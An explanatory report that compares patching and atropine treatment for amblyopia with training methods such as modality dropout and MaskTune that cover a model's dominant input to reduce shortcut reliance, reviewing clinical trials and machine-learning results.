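# Covering the dominant input: patching for amblyopia as a model for reducing shortcut reliance in trained models

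## Amblyopia, shortcuts and why a learner neglects a useful input

Amblyopia, or lazy eye, is reduced vision, usually in one eye, caused by abnormal visual experience in childhood rather than by damage to the eye. The eye typically looks normal, but the brain has learned to neglect its signal. The usual treatment puts the stronger eye at a disadvantage for a while, most simply by covering it, so that the brain has to use the weaker one.

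Machine-learning models, programs that adjust themselves to fit examples, often develop a similar problem. When two inputs each contain the answer, training tends to produce a model that relies on the easier one and makes little use of the other. One could treat the model as an eye doctor treats a child with amblyopia, by covering the easier input for part of training. Whether that is a good idea depends on how the neglect arises.

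### How an eye falls out of use

*Amblyopia in 2026* (Ibrahimi and García-Martínez, 2026) cites an estimate that amblyopia affected about 99 million people worldwide in 2019 and a projection that it will affect 222 million by 2040. Clinicians measure it with an eye chart, on which each line equals 0.1 logMAR (the logarithm of the smallest angle the eye can resolve). They typically diagnose amblyopia when the eyes differ by at least two lines with the right glasses on and there is a known cause.

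The causes all work by giving the young brain unequal or degraded input. In the visual cortex, signals from matching points on the two retinas normally arrive side by side, which lets the brain compare them and work out depth. Proudlock and Gottlob (2024), in *Are we any closer to optimising amblyopia treatment?*, point out how easily unequal input disturbs this arrangement in the first years of life. There are three main ways it happens:

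- Misaligned eyes (strabismus) point at different things, so the brain receives two images that do not match. An adult whose eyes go out of line sees double. A child's brain, being more adaptable, gets rid of the double vision by disregarding one eye.
- Unequal focus (anisometropia) means that one eye delivers a sharp image while the other delivers a blur. The eye with the clearer image usually becomes the dominant one.
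- A cataract, a clouding of the lens, stops a proper image from forming at all. If surgeons remove it too late, poor vision can persist behind a perfectly clear lens, because the cortex developed without that eye.

The *Brazilian best practice guidelines for amblyopia diagnosis and management* distinguish two mechanisms of amblyopia, abnormal interaction between the eyes and deprivation. Cataracts in both eyes involve only deprivation. Unequal focus between the eyes involves both mechanisms, as does a cataract in one eye. Strabismus involves only abnormal interaction. It is the closest match to a model that neglects a useful input, because the turned eye can receive a good image that the brain still neglects.

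The evidence that early experience does this comes largely from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who shared in the 1981 Nobel Prize for the work. According to the clinical reference MedLink (2003), they blocked the light to one eye in kittens and young monkeys, which impaired the animals' vision and changed the anatomy of their visual cortex. The same deprivation in adult animals had neither effect. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that there is a critical period, an early stage of learning in which a temporary deficit does lasting harm.

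Suppression is the brain's discounting of one eye's signal while both eyes are open. Chen, He and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Patching and Suppression in Amblyopia* by showing children a pattern of horizontal stripes, shifted slightly in opposite directions, by equal amounts, for the two eyes. If both eyes count equally, the shifts cancel and the stripes appear in the middle. The researchers kept the amblyopic eye's pattern at full contrast, varied the contrast of the other, and calculated the ratio of the stronger eye's contrast to the amblyopic eye's at which the two balanced. That ratio is about 0.93 for adults with normal vision. It averaged 0.25 for the ten amblyopic children, which means that the stronger eye needed only a quarter of the amblyopic eye's contrast to have equal influence on what they saw.

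### Handicapping the stronger eye

The stronger eye of a person with amblyopia is called the fellow eye, and doctors have treated amblyopia by hindering that eye for well over two centuries. MedLink traces the idea to the French naturalist Buffon, who in 1743 proposed covering the stronger eye to force the weak one to see better.

A child with amblyopia first wears glasses, if needed, because glasses alone are enough for some children. An opaque patch then covers the fellow eye for a set number of hours a day (four in the study by Chen and colleagues), so that the child has to use the amblyopic eye to see during those hours.

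Penalisation blurs the fellow eye without covering it. The blur usually comes from atropine eye drops, which temporarily paralyse the eye's focusing and widen the pupil. Patching removes the fellow eye's competing signal for part of the day, while atropine leaves the signal in place but makes it worse.

Neither treatment acts directly on the amblyopic eye or the suppression. Suppression may persist even as the weak eye improves. In the ten children Chen and colleagues studied, acuity rose over months of patching while the balance point hardly moved. Though the sample is small, the result suggests that how well the brain can see through an eye is separate from how much weight it gives that eye when both are open, and that a treatment may fix one without the other. The same distinction arises in models.

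### Shortcuts in trained models

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term. A common example is that most photographs of cows also show grass, so a program trained on them to label cows can do very well by detecting grass, and nothing in the data indicates that grass is the wrong feature to use.

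In the original demonstration, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*) put photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels described the water, the beach and the absence of people, and none named an animal. For another seaside picture, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

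Most of that paper describes a more careful test than a few photographs can provide. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, then tested it on the same species at other sites in the same region. It mislabelled 19% of images from the sites it had trained on and 41% from new ones. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. Cropping removes most of the scenery, so scenery is probably only part of what the classifier had wrongly learned to depend on.

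Ordinary testing does not catch shortcut reliance, because the test images usually come from the same pool as the training images. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes switched places, because it had learned their position and ignored their shape.

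The cases that matter for the comparison with amblyopia are those in which the neglected input was sufficient for the task. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) trained a deep network on handwritten digits, with colour added as a clue to each digit's identity. The network scored 99.9% on coloured test digits and 38.4% on ordinary ones. Every training image also contained the digit's shape, which networks easily learn to use when there is no colour clue.

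More data and larger models have not solved the problem. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that image models pick up traces of file compression and camera settings that people cannot see, because certain subjects tend to be photographed with certain cameras. When the researchers deliberately correlated compression settings with image categories, the models relied more on the settings as the correlation grew stronger, and strong correlations made them worse at recognising unaltered images. The older problem of relying on backgrounds also persists in models that handle both images and text. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how these models can name a missing object because its usual background is present.

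In this report, a channel is any separable source of information that a learner can use, such as an eye, a microphone, a modality like images or text, or a single feature like colour. The dominant channel is the one the learner relies on most. A weaker channel carries useful information that the learner neglects. In the cow example, grass is the dominant channel and the cow's shape is the weaker one.

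### Why the weaker channel stops learning

The simplest model that shows the effect has two channels and makes its prediction by adding them up:

prediction = w_s x_s + w_w x_w

Here x_s is the signal from the strong, dominant channel on a given example and x_w is the signal from the weaker one. The weights w_s and w_w are the numbers that training adjusts, and they set how much each signal counts. Both start near zero. After each example, the training procedure compares the prediction with the correct answer and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. For the weaker channel the nudge is

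change in w_w = (learning rate) × (correct answer − prediction) × x_w

where the learning rate is a small constant that sets the step size. The rule for w_s is the same, with x_s at the end.

The middle term is the remaining error, which both channels share. If x_s is the larger signal, w_s grows faster, and the prediction approaches the correct answer mostly because of x_s. Once the remaining error reaches zero, w_w stops changing too, however informative x_w may be.

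If the two signals always rise and fall together, the strong and weak channels contribute to the final prediction in the ratio of x_s squared to x_w squared. A channel with twice the signal therefore supplies four fifths of the answer, and the weaker one is neglected but still supplies a fifth. Extra layers increase this neglect. In a network with a hidden layer, each layer's updates are multiplied by the weights of the other, which are tiny at the start, so a feature grows slowly at first and then rapidly. The network can finish learning the strong feature before the weak one has grown much.

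Psychologists have found the same rule in animal learning. If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a tone to the light, the animal learns little or nothing about the tone. The standard explanation is that learning depends on surprise, and the food is no longer surprising because the light already predicts it.

The argument applies only when the two channels are correlated. Grass and cows, for example, compete because they appear together. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022), which had already drawn the parallel with misaligned and lazy eyes, analyses a one-layer model whose inputs are uncorrelated. In that model, the average update to one weight does not depend on the other weights. Whatever x_s explains is unrelated to x_w, so removing it does not change the average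 update to w_w.

Kleinman and colleagues also found that, once they added a hidden layer, disabling one input could block the early learning of a different, useful one. This complicates the use of covering to fix neglect. Channels in a deep network can aid each other's learning as well as compete, and the two-weight model captures only the competition.

Most classifiers do not use squared error, but their branches still share an error term. In *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) write out the updates for a network with one branch for sound and one for pictures. Both updates contain the same factor, the predicted probabilities minus the correct label. With this kind of loss, the factor shrinks as the model grows confident in the correct label but never quite reaches zero, so the weaker branch keeps learning, but very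 slowly.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this effect and proves that, in a simplified network with two overlapping features, making the stronger feature stronger reduces what the network finally learns about the other. The paper also demonstrates the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When a slight shift of the points made it just possible to separate the classes with a straight line, a network that had used both directions then used only one. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting brought the second direction back.

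The dominant channel is not necessarily the better one. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which the channel learned first reduces the error less than the channel learned second. Neglect can also be useful. As *Gradient Starvation* notes, ignoring the other features can protect a model from fitting noise if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as it was in training.

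The Brazilian guidelines describe strabismic amblyopia as the product of active inhibition, in which the visual pathway suppresses the signal from the turned eye. The two-weight model has no such inhibition, and its weaker channel contributes little only because that channel's weight never grew.

### The question and three answers

If the weaker channel stops learning because the dominant one has already removed the error, then covering the dominant one should bring the error back and give the weaker channel something to learn from. This follows from the update rule, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the learner will keep using the weaker channel once the dominant one is uncovered. That matters because patients eventually take the patch off, and most models will have both inputs when they are put to use.

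One answer is to remove or degrade the dominant channel in some or all of the training examples and rely on what the model then learns from the weaker channel. The best-known version is modality dropout, which blanks a whole modality, such as all images, in randomly chosen examples. *MOSAIC* (2026) lists it among the established remedies for models that rely too much on one modality.

An alternative to covering the dominant channel is to keep both channels present and rebalance them. Some methods shrink the dominant channel's updates. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, instead check separately how much each channel has learned, then enlarge the weaker channel's updates. The clinical counterpart is dichoptic treatment, which shows each eye its own image and weakens the stronger eye's image so that the two eyes work together.

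The remaining answer is to leave the learned features alone and change only how the model uses them. *MSCR* (2026) does this with a training objective that penalises the part of the network that combines the channels for depending too heavily on either one. The objective also blocks this penalty from altering the parts that process each channel.

The third answer makes sense only if ordinary training has already produced usable features in the weaker channel. The update rule implies that learning in that channel will stop early, but usable features may have formed by then. If they have, covering the dominant channel is a roundabout way of getting the model to use them. If they have not, changing how the channels are combined cannot supply them, and the choice is between covering and rebalancing.

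## The case for covering the stronger eye

Vision in the amblyopic eye usually improves after children wear a patch over the stronger eye. This supports patching only if their vision improves more than it would have without the patch, and several randomised trials provide evidence on this. The Pediatric Eye Disease Investigator Group (PEDIG), a research network, ran most of these trials, largely with children aged three to six.

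The trials grade vision with scores such as 20/40, meaning the child can read at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read at 40. Moderate amblyopia is roughly 20/40 to 20/80, and severe amblyopia is 20/100 to 20/400. On an eye chart, 20/40 is three lines worse than normal and 20/100 is seven lines worse.

### What glasses achieve alone

Most children in these trials wear glasses as well as a patch, and glasses alone can substantially improve vision in the amblyopic eye. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's 2022 treatment guideline, *Amblyopia PPP*, collects PEDIG's results. Among 84 children with unequal focus treated only with glasses for up to 30 weeks, 77% gained two lines in the amblyopic eye, and the amblyopia resolved in 27%. PEDIG also followed 146 children with strabismus, some of whom also had unequal focus. They gained an average of 2.6 lines over 28 weeks, and the amblyopia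 resolved in 32%. Children with strabismus alone gained more than those with both problems (3.2 lines against 2.3). This is surprising because blur is not thought to be the main cause of amblyopia in children with strabismus alone.

Neither study had a comparison group without glasses, so some of the gain may have come from the children growing older or getting used to the eye chart. Still, if a child starts glasses and a patch on the same day, the glasses probably account for part of any later improvement.

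### What the patch adds

To isolate the effect of patching, PEDIG had children wear glasses until their vision stopped improving, then randomly assigned 180 of them, aged three to six, either to add two hours of patching a day or to continue with glasses alone. After five weeks, the patched group had gained 1.1 lines on the eye chart and the glasses group 0.5. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Because the glasses group also improved, a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the benefit of patching by about half a line.

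The patched children also spent an hour a day on close-up tasks, which might have helped. PEDIG later tested this in 425 children who all wore a patch for two hours a day. Those who did close-up activities gained 2.5 lines in eight weeks and those who did distance activities gained 2.6, so the type of task doesn't seem to matter.

The success rates differ more clearly in older children. PEDIG randomised 507 children aged 7 to 17 to glasses alone or glasses with further treatment. Among those under 13 with moderate amblyopia, 36% of the children given patching and atropine as well as glasses reached 20/25 or better within six months, compared with 14% of those given glasses alone. Among those under 13 with severe amblyopia, 23% reached 20/40 with added patching and 5% without it.

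The European trial EuPatch tested much heavier patching. Proudlock, Hisaund and colleagues (*Extended optical treatment versus early patching with an intensive patching regimen*, 2024) enrolled 334 children aged three to eight who had never worn glasses, at 30 hospitals in five countries. One group followed the usual approach of wearing glasses for 18 weeks before starting to patch, and the other wore them for only three weeks first. Both groups then started on ten hours of patching a day, six days a week. The researchers counted treatment as successful if the two eyes came within two lines of each other on an eye chart.

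After 12 weeks of patching, treatment had succeeded for 67% of the early group and 54% of the late group. Part of that 13-point difference comes from dropouts, whom the researchers counted as failures. Twenty-two children left the late group and eight left the early one. Among the children whose eyes the researchers measured, the success rates were about 71% and 63%. Dropouts don't explain the whole advantage, because among the measured children, the difference in vision between the two eyes was about half a line on the eye chart smaller in the early group. The result was similar when the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically.

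Since both groups eventually wore patches, that result is about when to start. To judge the effect of covering itself, it's better to compare the groups before the late group began to patch. After 15 weeks, including 12 of patching, 67% of the early group had succeeded. After 18 weeks with only glasses, 27% of the late group had. The average gap between the eyes had shrunk from 5.9 lines to 1.6 in the early group, and from 5.6 to 3.6 in the late one. Intensive patching therefore closed roughly two more lines of the gap than glasses did in a similar time. The examiners knew which group each child was in, which could have biased the measurements, and a gap can also narrow because the fellow eye gets worse, but it is hard to explain a difference of 40 percentage points by these problems alone.

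Some children don't need the patch. In the late group, glasses alone succeeded for 68% of children who were under five years and four months old and had milder amblyopia, but for none of those who had both severe amblyopia and a difference of at least three dioptres (the unit of lens power) between the eyes. Proudlock and colleagues used these categories to predict outcomes in other groups of children and were right 90% of the time in British data but only 62% in American data, so the cut-offs are a rough guide.

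### Blurring instead of covering

The American Academy of Ophthalmology attributes the benefit of patching to a drop in neural signals from the stronger eye, a drop that researchers have recorded in the visual cortex of animals.

Atropine affects the fellow eye's near vision more than its distance vision, because the eye needs its focusing mostly for near objects. If the child wears the right glasses, the fellow eye still sees distant objects clearly, but a book or a toy looks blurred. The child may then switch to the amblyopic eye for close work and keep using the fellow eye for everything else.

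If the fellow eye still sees better than the amblyopic one despite the blur, the child has little reason to make that switch. This is why the *Brazilian best practice guidelines for amblyopia diagnosis and management* recommend atropine for farsighted children whose amblyopic eye sees better than the fellow eye once the drops have taken effect. A farsighted eye has to focus even for distant objects, so under atropine it loses distance vision too without its corrective lens. In a trial of 180 children, PEDIG increased the blur for half of them by replacing the fellow eye's corrective lens with a plain one. After 18 weeks, that group had gained 2.8 lines, against 2.4 with atropine alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

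The main comparison of atropine with patching is PEDIG's *A randomized trial of atropine vs patching for treatment of moderate amblyopia* (2002), which enrolled 419 children under seven at 47 clinics. Acuity in their amblyopic eyes ranged from 20/40 to 20/100. One group used atropine daily, and the other wore a patch for anywhere from six hours a day to all waking hours, as *The course of moderate amblyopia treated with patching in children* (2003) describes. After six months, the patched children had gained 3.16 lines of visual acuity and the atropine group 2.84. By two years, the gains were 3.7 and 3.6 lines.

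The trial had no group on glasses alone, so it shows that the two treatments perform similarly but not how much either adds to glasses. The US National Eye Institute's page on the *Amblyopia Treatment Study* notes that a child who responded poorly to one treatment could later have the other, so the two-year figures compare the choice of first treatment more than the treatments themselves.

However, other trials also found similar gains from atropine and patching. *Patching vs Atropine to Treat Amblyopia in Children* (Scheiman, Hertle and colleagues) compared weekend atropine with two hours of daily patching in 193 children aged 7 to 12. After 17 weeks, the gains were about 1.5 lines with atropine and 1.7 with patching, which met the trial's preset standard for equivalence. *A Randomized Trial of Atropine vs Patching for Treatment of Moderate Amblyopia* (Medghalchi and Dalili, 2011) followed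 120 children aged 4 to 10 in Iran for two years and recorded gains of 3.8 lines with patching and 3.7 with atropine twice a week.

Martinez-Perez and Oliveira (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of RCTs*, also call the two treatments equivalent, but their pooled estimate is weak support for that, and the individual trials are better evidence. The estimate combines only two trials whose results disagreed, and its margin of error includes differences of more than a line.

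A translucent filter on the fellow eye's spectacle lens is a milder handicap still, since it degrades that eye's view without blocking it. In a PEDIG trial of 186 children aged three to nine, 36% of those with the filter reached 20/25 after 24 weeks, against 31% of those who patched for two hours a day. For moderate amblyopia, then, degrading the fellow eye's image may be enough.

### How many hours are enough

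Doctors once favoured patching for the whole day. PEDIG tested whether that was necessary in two four-month trials with children aged three to six. In *A randomized trial of patching regimens for treatment of moderate amblyopia*, Repka, Beck and colleagues assigned 189 children at 35 clinics to two or six hours of patching a day, and both groups gained 2.4 lines. The other trial compared six hours with all or nearly all waking hours in 175 children with severe amblyopia. The six-hour group gained 4.8 lines and the full-time group gained 4.7.

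Taken at face value, these results suggest that patching briefly each day works as well as patching for longer. A child who patches for two hours a day still has both eyes open for most of the day, so the amblyopic eye can apparently improve despite daily competition from the stronger eye.

The trials compared prescribed hours, but children often wear the patch for less time than that. Small sensors attached to the patch can record actual wear, and according to Martinez-Perez and Oliveira, studies using them have found that children wear the patch for 40% to 57% of the prescribed time. They also describe a trial in which 97 children were prescribed either 6 or 12 hours a day. The sensors recorded averages of 4.2 and 6.2 hours, so doubling the prescription added only two hours of wear a day. Vision improved by about two and a half lines in both groups.

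Sensor studies also show that vision improves roughly in proportion to the hours worn, at least over the first 400 hours. This seems to conflict with the equal gains from prescribing two and six hours a day. Over four months, those prescriptions come to about 240 and 720 hours. If children wore the patch for half the prescribed time, the totals would be 120 and 360 hours, both within the range where more hours should help. Perhaps the six-hour group wore the patch for a much smaller share of its prescribed time. Or perhaps the families who manage more hours differ in other ways that also help, such as keeping the child's glasses on. The trials cannot settle the question without data on how long each child wore the patch.

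More hours do help some children. PEDIG took 169 children aged three to seven who had stopped improving on two hours of patching a day and moved about half of them to six. Ten weeks later, the six-hour group had gained 1.2 lines and the two-hour group 0.5. Two hours is therefore a sensible starting dose, but not the largest useful one.

Atropine doses follow a similar pattern. In a study of 168 children, vision in the weaker eye improved by 2.3 lines over four months with either weekend or daily drops. The comparison is less informative than it looks because atropine's effect lasts for days. The American Academy of Ophthalmology advises stopping atropine at least a week before testing the fellow eye, so a child on weekend drops may have some blur all week.

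Atropine is also easier to stick to because it is long-acting and a child can't undo an eye drop the way they can pull off a patch. In a small trial of 36 children that Martinez-Perez and Oliveira review, adherence was 94% with atropine and 55% with patching. Adherence to patching was higher in EuPatch, perhaps because families received motivational materials. Sensors recorded a median of more than 70% of the prescribed hours, but 45% of the readings were missing, and Proudlock and colleagues suspect that the most motivated families were the ones who kept using the sensors.

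### The children who stay amblyopic

Even with treatment, many children do not reach normal vision. In PEDIG's 2002 trial, about a quarter neither reached 20/30 nor gained three lines in six months. Scaramuzzi, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Fixational eye movements abnormalities and rate of visual acuity and stereoacuity improvement*, write that up to 40% of patched children are left with some amblyopia. In their own group of 40, children with unequal focus alone stopped improving after about nine months on average, while those with strabismus took about 22 months.

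Poor adherence presumably explains some of this, but there also seems to be a limit to how much covering can help. PEDIG recruited 55 children who had stopped improving on six hours of daily patching or on daily atropine, and gave half of them both treatments. After ten weeks, that group had gained 0.56 lines, compared with 0.53 for the other half, whose treatment doctors were gradually reducing.

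Proudlock and Gottlob instead argue that the disappointing results show doctors gave up on higher doses too early. They point to a large clinic that followed PEDIG's recommended doses and had success rates of 71% for moderate amblyopia and 40% for severe, compared with 81% and 67% in trials. But *Current Management of Amblyopia with New Technologies for Binocular Treatment* describes the same clinic's outcomes as comparable to PEDIG's. EuPatch cannot resolve the disagreement, because both of its groups started on the same high dose.

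The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends glasses first, then two hours of patching a day or twice-weekly atropine if moderate amblyopia remains. For more severe amblyopia, it notes that doctors often prescribe six or more hours of patching a day. If a child stops improving, it suggests a higher dose or a different treatment. Doctors should check the stronger eye throughout, since either treatment can reduce its vision. They should also taper the treatment, because about a quarter of successfully treated children have a recurrence within a year.

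EuPatch has cast doubt on the long period of wearing glasses alone before patching. BMJ Best Practice, a reference for doctors, now warns that this delay may lower the chance of success. But the trial tested ten hours of patching a day, and most children start on far less. In 2020 PEDIG began a similar trial to find out whether starting early also helps at two hours a day.

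## The case for covering the dominant input in training

Patching's closest counterparts in machine learning are methods that hide or degrade the dominant channel during training. Researchers have used them for more than a decade, at first mainly to prepare models for sensor failures.

### Blanking a whole input

In *ModDrop*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) trained a network to recognise 20 Italian hand gestures from video of each hand, motion capture of the upper body and recorded speech. They first trained a separate branch for each kind of input, then joined the branches and trained the whole network. During this joint training, they replaced each input with zeros in a random 10% of examples.

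When every input was present at test time, accuracy was 96.8% with or without blanking. But without motion capture, the network trained in the ordinary way got 38.4% of gestures right, while the one trained with blanking got 92.8%. Without speech, the figures were 84.1% and 92.6%.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) used blanking against a shortcut in a network that learned to drive by imitating recordings of expert drivers. One of the network's inputs was the car's own recent path, which is a very good predictor of what an expert will do next. The network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the path shows that the car is already slowing down. This works on the recordings, but when the network is driving, no expert starts the braking, so the car never stops. To prevent this, *ChauffeurNet* hid the past path in half of the training examples and showed only the car's current position.

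The resulting models stopped at stop signs in simulation. However, every model in the comparison, including the simplest, was trained this way, so the experiments do not show how much hiding the path helped.

The two-weight model from the first section shows why blanking should work. Let S be the strong channel's contribution to the prediction (w_s x_s), W the weaker channel's contribution (w_w x_w) and y the correct answer. Suppose the strong channel is missing from a fraction q of the examples. The remaining error is y − S − W when the strong channel is present and y − W when it is missing, so the average update to the weaker channel's weight is proportional to

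(1 − q)(y − S − W) + q(y − W) = y − W − (1 − q)S

If the strong channel already supplies the whole answer, then S = y and W = 0, so this equals qy. Without blanking, q is zero and the weaker channel has stopped learning, but blanking restarts its learning at a speed that depends on q.

In this model, the prediction eventually comes entirely from the weaker channel. The strong channel's weight changes only when that channel is present, and it settles when S + W = y. The weaker channel's weight then settles only when W = y, which leaves S at zero. This happens however small q is, as long as the weaker channel can predict the answer perfectly.

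In practice, the weaker channel is usually noisy, so the amount of blanking matters. If the strong channel is exact and the noise in the weaker one has a tenth of the variance of its signal, the best solution gives the weaker channel no weight without blanking, half the weight under 10% blanking, and five sixths under 50% blanking. Without blanking, the exact channel is always available, so using the noisy one would only add error.

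Neverova and colleagues blanked every channel at the same rate, which has a milder effect. With two equally informative channels, each contributes y/(2 − q), even if one signal is much stronger than the other. At a rate of 10%, each supplies about 53% of the answer, so the prediction overshoots slightly when both are present, a small example of how covering can reduce accuracy when all the inputs are available.

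Blanking probably produced the jump from 38.4% to 92.8% more by enabling the network to use its existing video features without motion capture than by improving those features. Neverova and colleagues had already trained each branch to recognise gestures alone, and the video branches did so about as well as the motion-capture branch, so the useful video features existed before any blanking began. Ordinary joint training seems to have left the network unable to use them without motion capture.

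Testing with motion capture missing is also like testing an amblyopic eye while the fellow eye is covered. It shows what the weaker channel can do alone, but not how much weight it has when both are available. Corrupting the dominant channel while leaving it in place more closely tests that weight. When Neverova and colleagues added heavy noise to the motion capture, accuracy was 93.3% after ordinary training and 94.3% after training with blanking. This benefit is much smaller than when motion capture was missing, though there was also less room for improvement.

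### Recent results with every input present

Two studies from 2026 tested whether blanking inputs during training helps when no input is missing at test time. In *When More Modalities Hurt*, Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort 885 truck engine faults into five types, using technicians' written complaints, fault codes from the truck's computer and sensor readings. With the complaints alone, accuracy was 65.3%. Adding the fault codes and randomly blanking each input in 20% of training batches raised accuracy to 68.8%.

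That difference of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and most of it came from adding the fault codes. Training on the same two inputs without blanking gave 67.9%, so blanking added only 0.9 points. Zafar and colleagues emphasise fuel-system faults, of which the network identified 38% with fault codes and blanking, compared with 15% from complaints alone. But there were only 60 such faults, and this comparison also changes both the inputs and the training method.

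Liang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, recorded volunteers doing everyday tasks, such as packing luggage, with motion capture, muscle sensors, eye trackers and wearable motion sensors. They trained a network to identify which of eight tasks each recording showed, and scored it by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each task equal weight. Blanking each input in 30% of training examples raised the score from 0.460 to 0.480 when all four inputs were present. This gain is small compared with the variation in scores between groups of volunteers, which had a standard deviation of about 0.06.

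Blanking did not end the network's dependence on motion capture either. The score of the network trained with blanking fell to 0.338 without motion capture, and to 0.153, close to guessing, with muscle sensors alone. The muscle sensors covered only the right forearm, so they may carry too little information about the task for covering the dominant input to help much.

These modest gains are not strong evidence against covering. In both studies, the dominant input was as reliable in testing as in training, so relying on it did little harm. Covering should help most when the dominant input becomes misleading, and measuring that benefit requires a test where this happens.

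### Masking whatever the model found first

Blanking a whole input requires someone to have divided the inputs into channels already. In a photograph of a cow on grass, both channels are in the same image, and the developer may not know that grass is the problem. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, use the trained model itself to find out what to cover. Their method has four steps:

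1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the original images.
2. For each training image, compute a saliency map, a rough heat map of how much each region contributed to the model's prediction.
3. Blank out every region that scores more than two standard deviations above the mean for that image.
4. Train the model for one more epoch (one pass through the data) on the masked images, with a low learning rate.

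Of the methods here, this is the closest to patching, because the model has already learned to favour one channel before the covering starts. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose the masking threshold by trial. A threshold at the mean, or one standard deviation above it, masked too much of the image, and a threshold three standard deviations above it masked too little.

They limited the extra training to one epoch because longer training, or a higher learning rate, made the model forget the features it had learned first. They do not explain the forgetting, and the two-weight model does not predict it, because a weight does not change on examples where its signal is zero. But a deep network processes many features through the same layers, so updates that improve the new feature can disrupt the old one. Their training also used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step,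 and training on the masked images does little to restore the weights behind the old feature.

If one short, gentle pass is enough to change what a model relies on, the weaker feature had probably formed at least partly during ordinary training.

#### A test in which the shortcut misleads

The clearest test used handwritten digits. The model had to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. In training, a small blue square appeared in the corner of 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones. At test time, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put the square on every high digit and none of the low ones, so a model that relied on the square would get nearly everything wrong.

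After MaskTune, the model scored 98.3% on the reversed images and 98.5% on ordinary digits. As a control, the researchers masked randomly placed windows of various sizes instead of the salient regions. With these random masks, the model scored 59.1% and 91.0%, so the benefit depended on covering the right part of the image. The researchers ran this control only on digits, so some of the improvement on the photographs described below could come from extra training with any kind of mask.

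One round of masking was not enough when each affected image had two shortcuts, both coloured patches. Accuracy on the reversed images was 25% to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It rose to 97% after a second round that added new masks to the old ones. When the second round masked only the newly found regions and uncovered the earlier ones, accuracy was only about 31%, and a third round of this kind lowered it to 25%.

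The model apparently went back to whichever patch it could see. This suggests that covering a shortcut does not keep a model from using it again once it is uncovered, at least while training continues and the shortcut still predicts the answer. It also means a developer has to decide how many rounds to run without knowing how many shortcuts there are. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the model can no longer fit the masked training data.

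#### Results on photographs

The other tests used photographs. In CelebA, the task was to label celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. Waterbirds has birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, most of which match the bird's usual habitat. The Background Challenge replaces or removes the background in photographs of nine types of object. "Worst group" in the table means accuracy on whichever combination, such as blond men, the model handles worst.

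| Test | Ordinary training (%) | MaskTune (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 47.2 | 78.0 |
| CelebA, average | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds, average | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Background Challenge, original images | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Background from another image of the same class | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| Background from a random class | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| Background removed | 85.6 | 88.1 |

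The CelebA result is the most impressive because MaskTune used no labels showing which images belonged to the rare group. The best other method without such labels reached 55.0% on the worst group. Some methods that used the labels to choose between models did better than MaskTune, reaching up to 83.2%.

On Waterbirds, cleaning the data helped more than masking. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some images contained a second bird and some species had the wrong label. After they fixed these problems, a model trained the ordinary way scored 80.8% on the worst group, compared with the published 60%. Masking then added 5.6 points. Bad labels may therefore have caused some of the apparent shortcut reliance in the original benchmark.

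MaskTune's gains on the Background Challenge are small. It gained three points on random backgrounds, the most direct test of whether a model depends on scenery, and most of the model's difficulty with unfamiliar backgrounds remained. Another method scored 81.1% on the same test.

### Why a second solution need not be better

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for masking, Proposition 1. They assume that training always finds the simplest model that fits the training data perfectly. Suppose ordinary training produces model A, and further training on masked images produces model B. If B also fits the original data, then B cannot be simpler than A, because ordinary training would have found B instead.

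The proof is correct, but it shows very little. B could be exactly as complex as A, and the argument doesn't require B to use a better feature. If A labels cows by detecting grass, B might detect fences. If A already uses the cow's shape, masking the shape could make B rely on grass, and B would then be more complex and worse.

The assumptions are also hard to meet. Training for one epoch at a low learning rate is not a search for the simplest solution, and a model that has just trained on masked images may not fit the original ones perfectly. The case for MaskTune therefore depends on its experiments and on the hope that a model usually finds shortcuts first.

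One way to reduce the risk is to keep both models. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for an answer and decline to answer when the product is low. For a simple linear case, they prove that the models agree on a new example exactly when the masked feature has the same relation to the other features as it had in training. A cow on a beach would break that relation, and the models' disagreement would be a warning. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, declining to classify about 5% of images reduced the error rate from 9.0% to 6.5%. This method avoids having to decide which feature to trust, though it does not teach either model to handle images like the cow on the beach.

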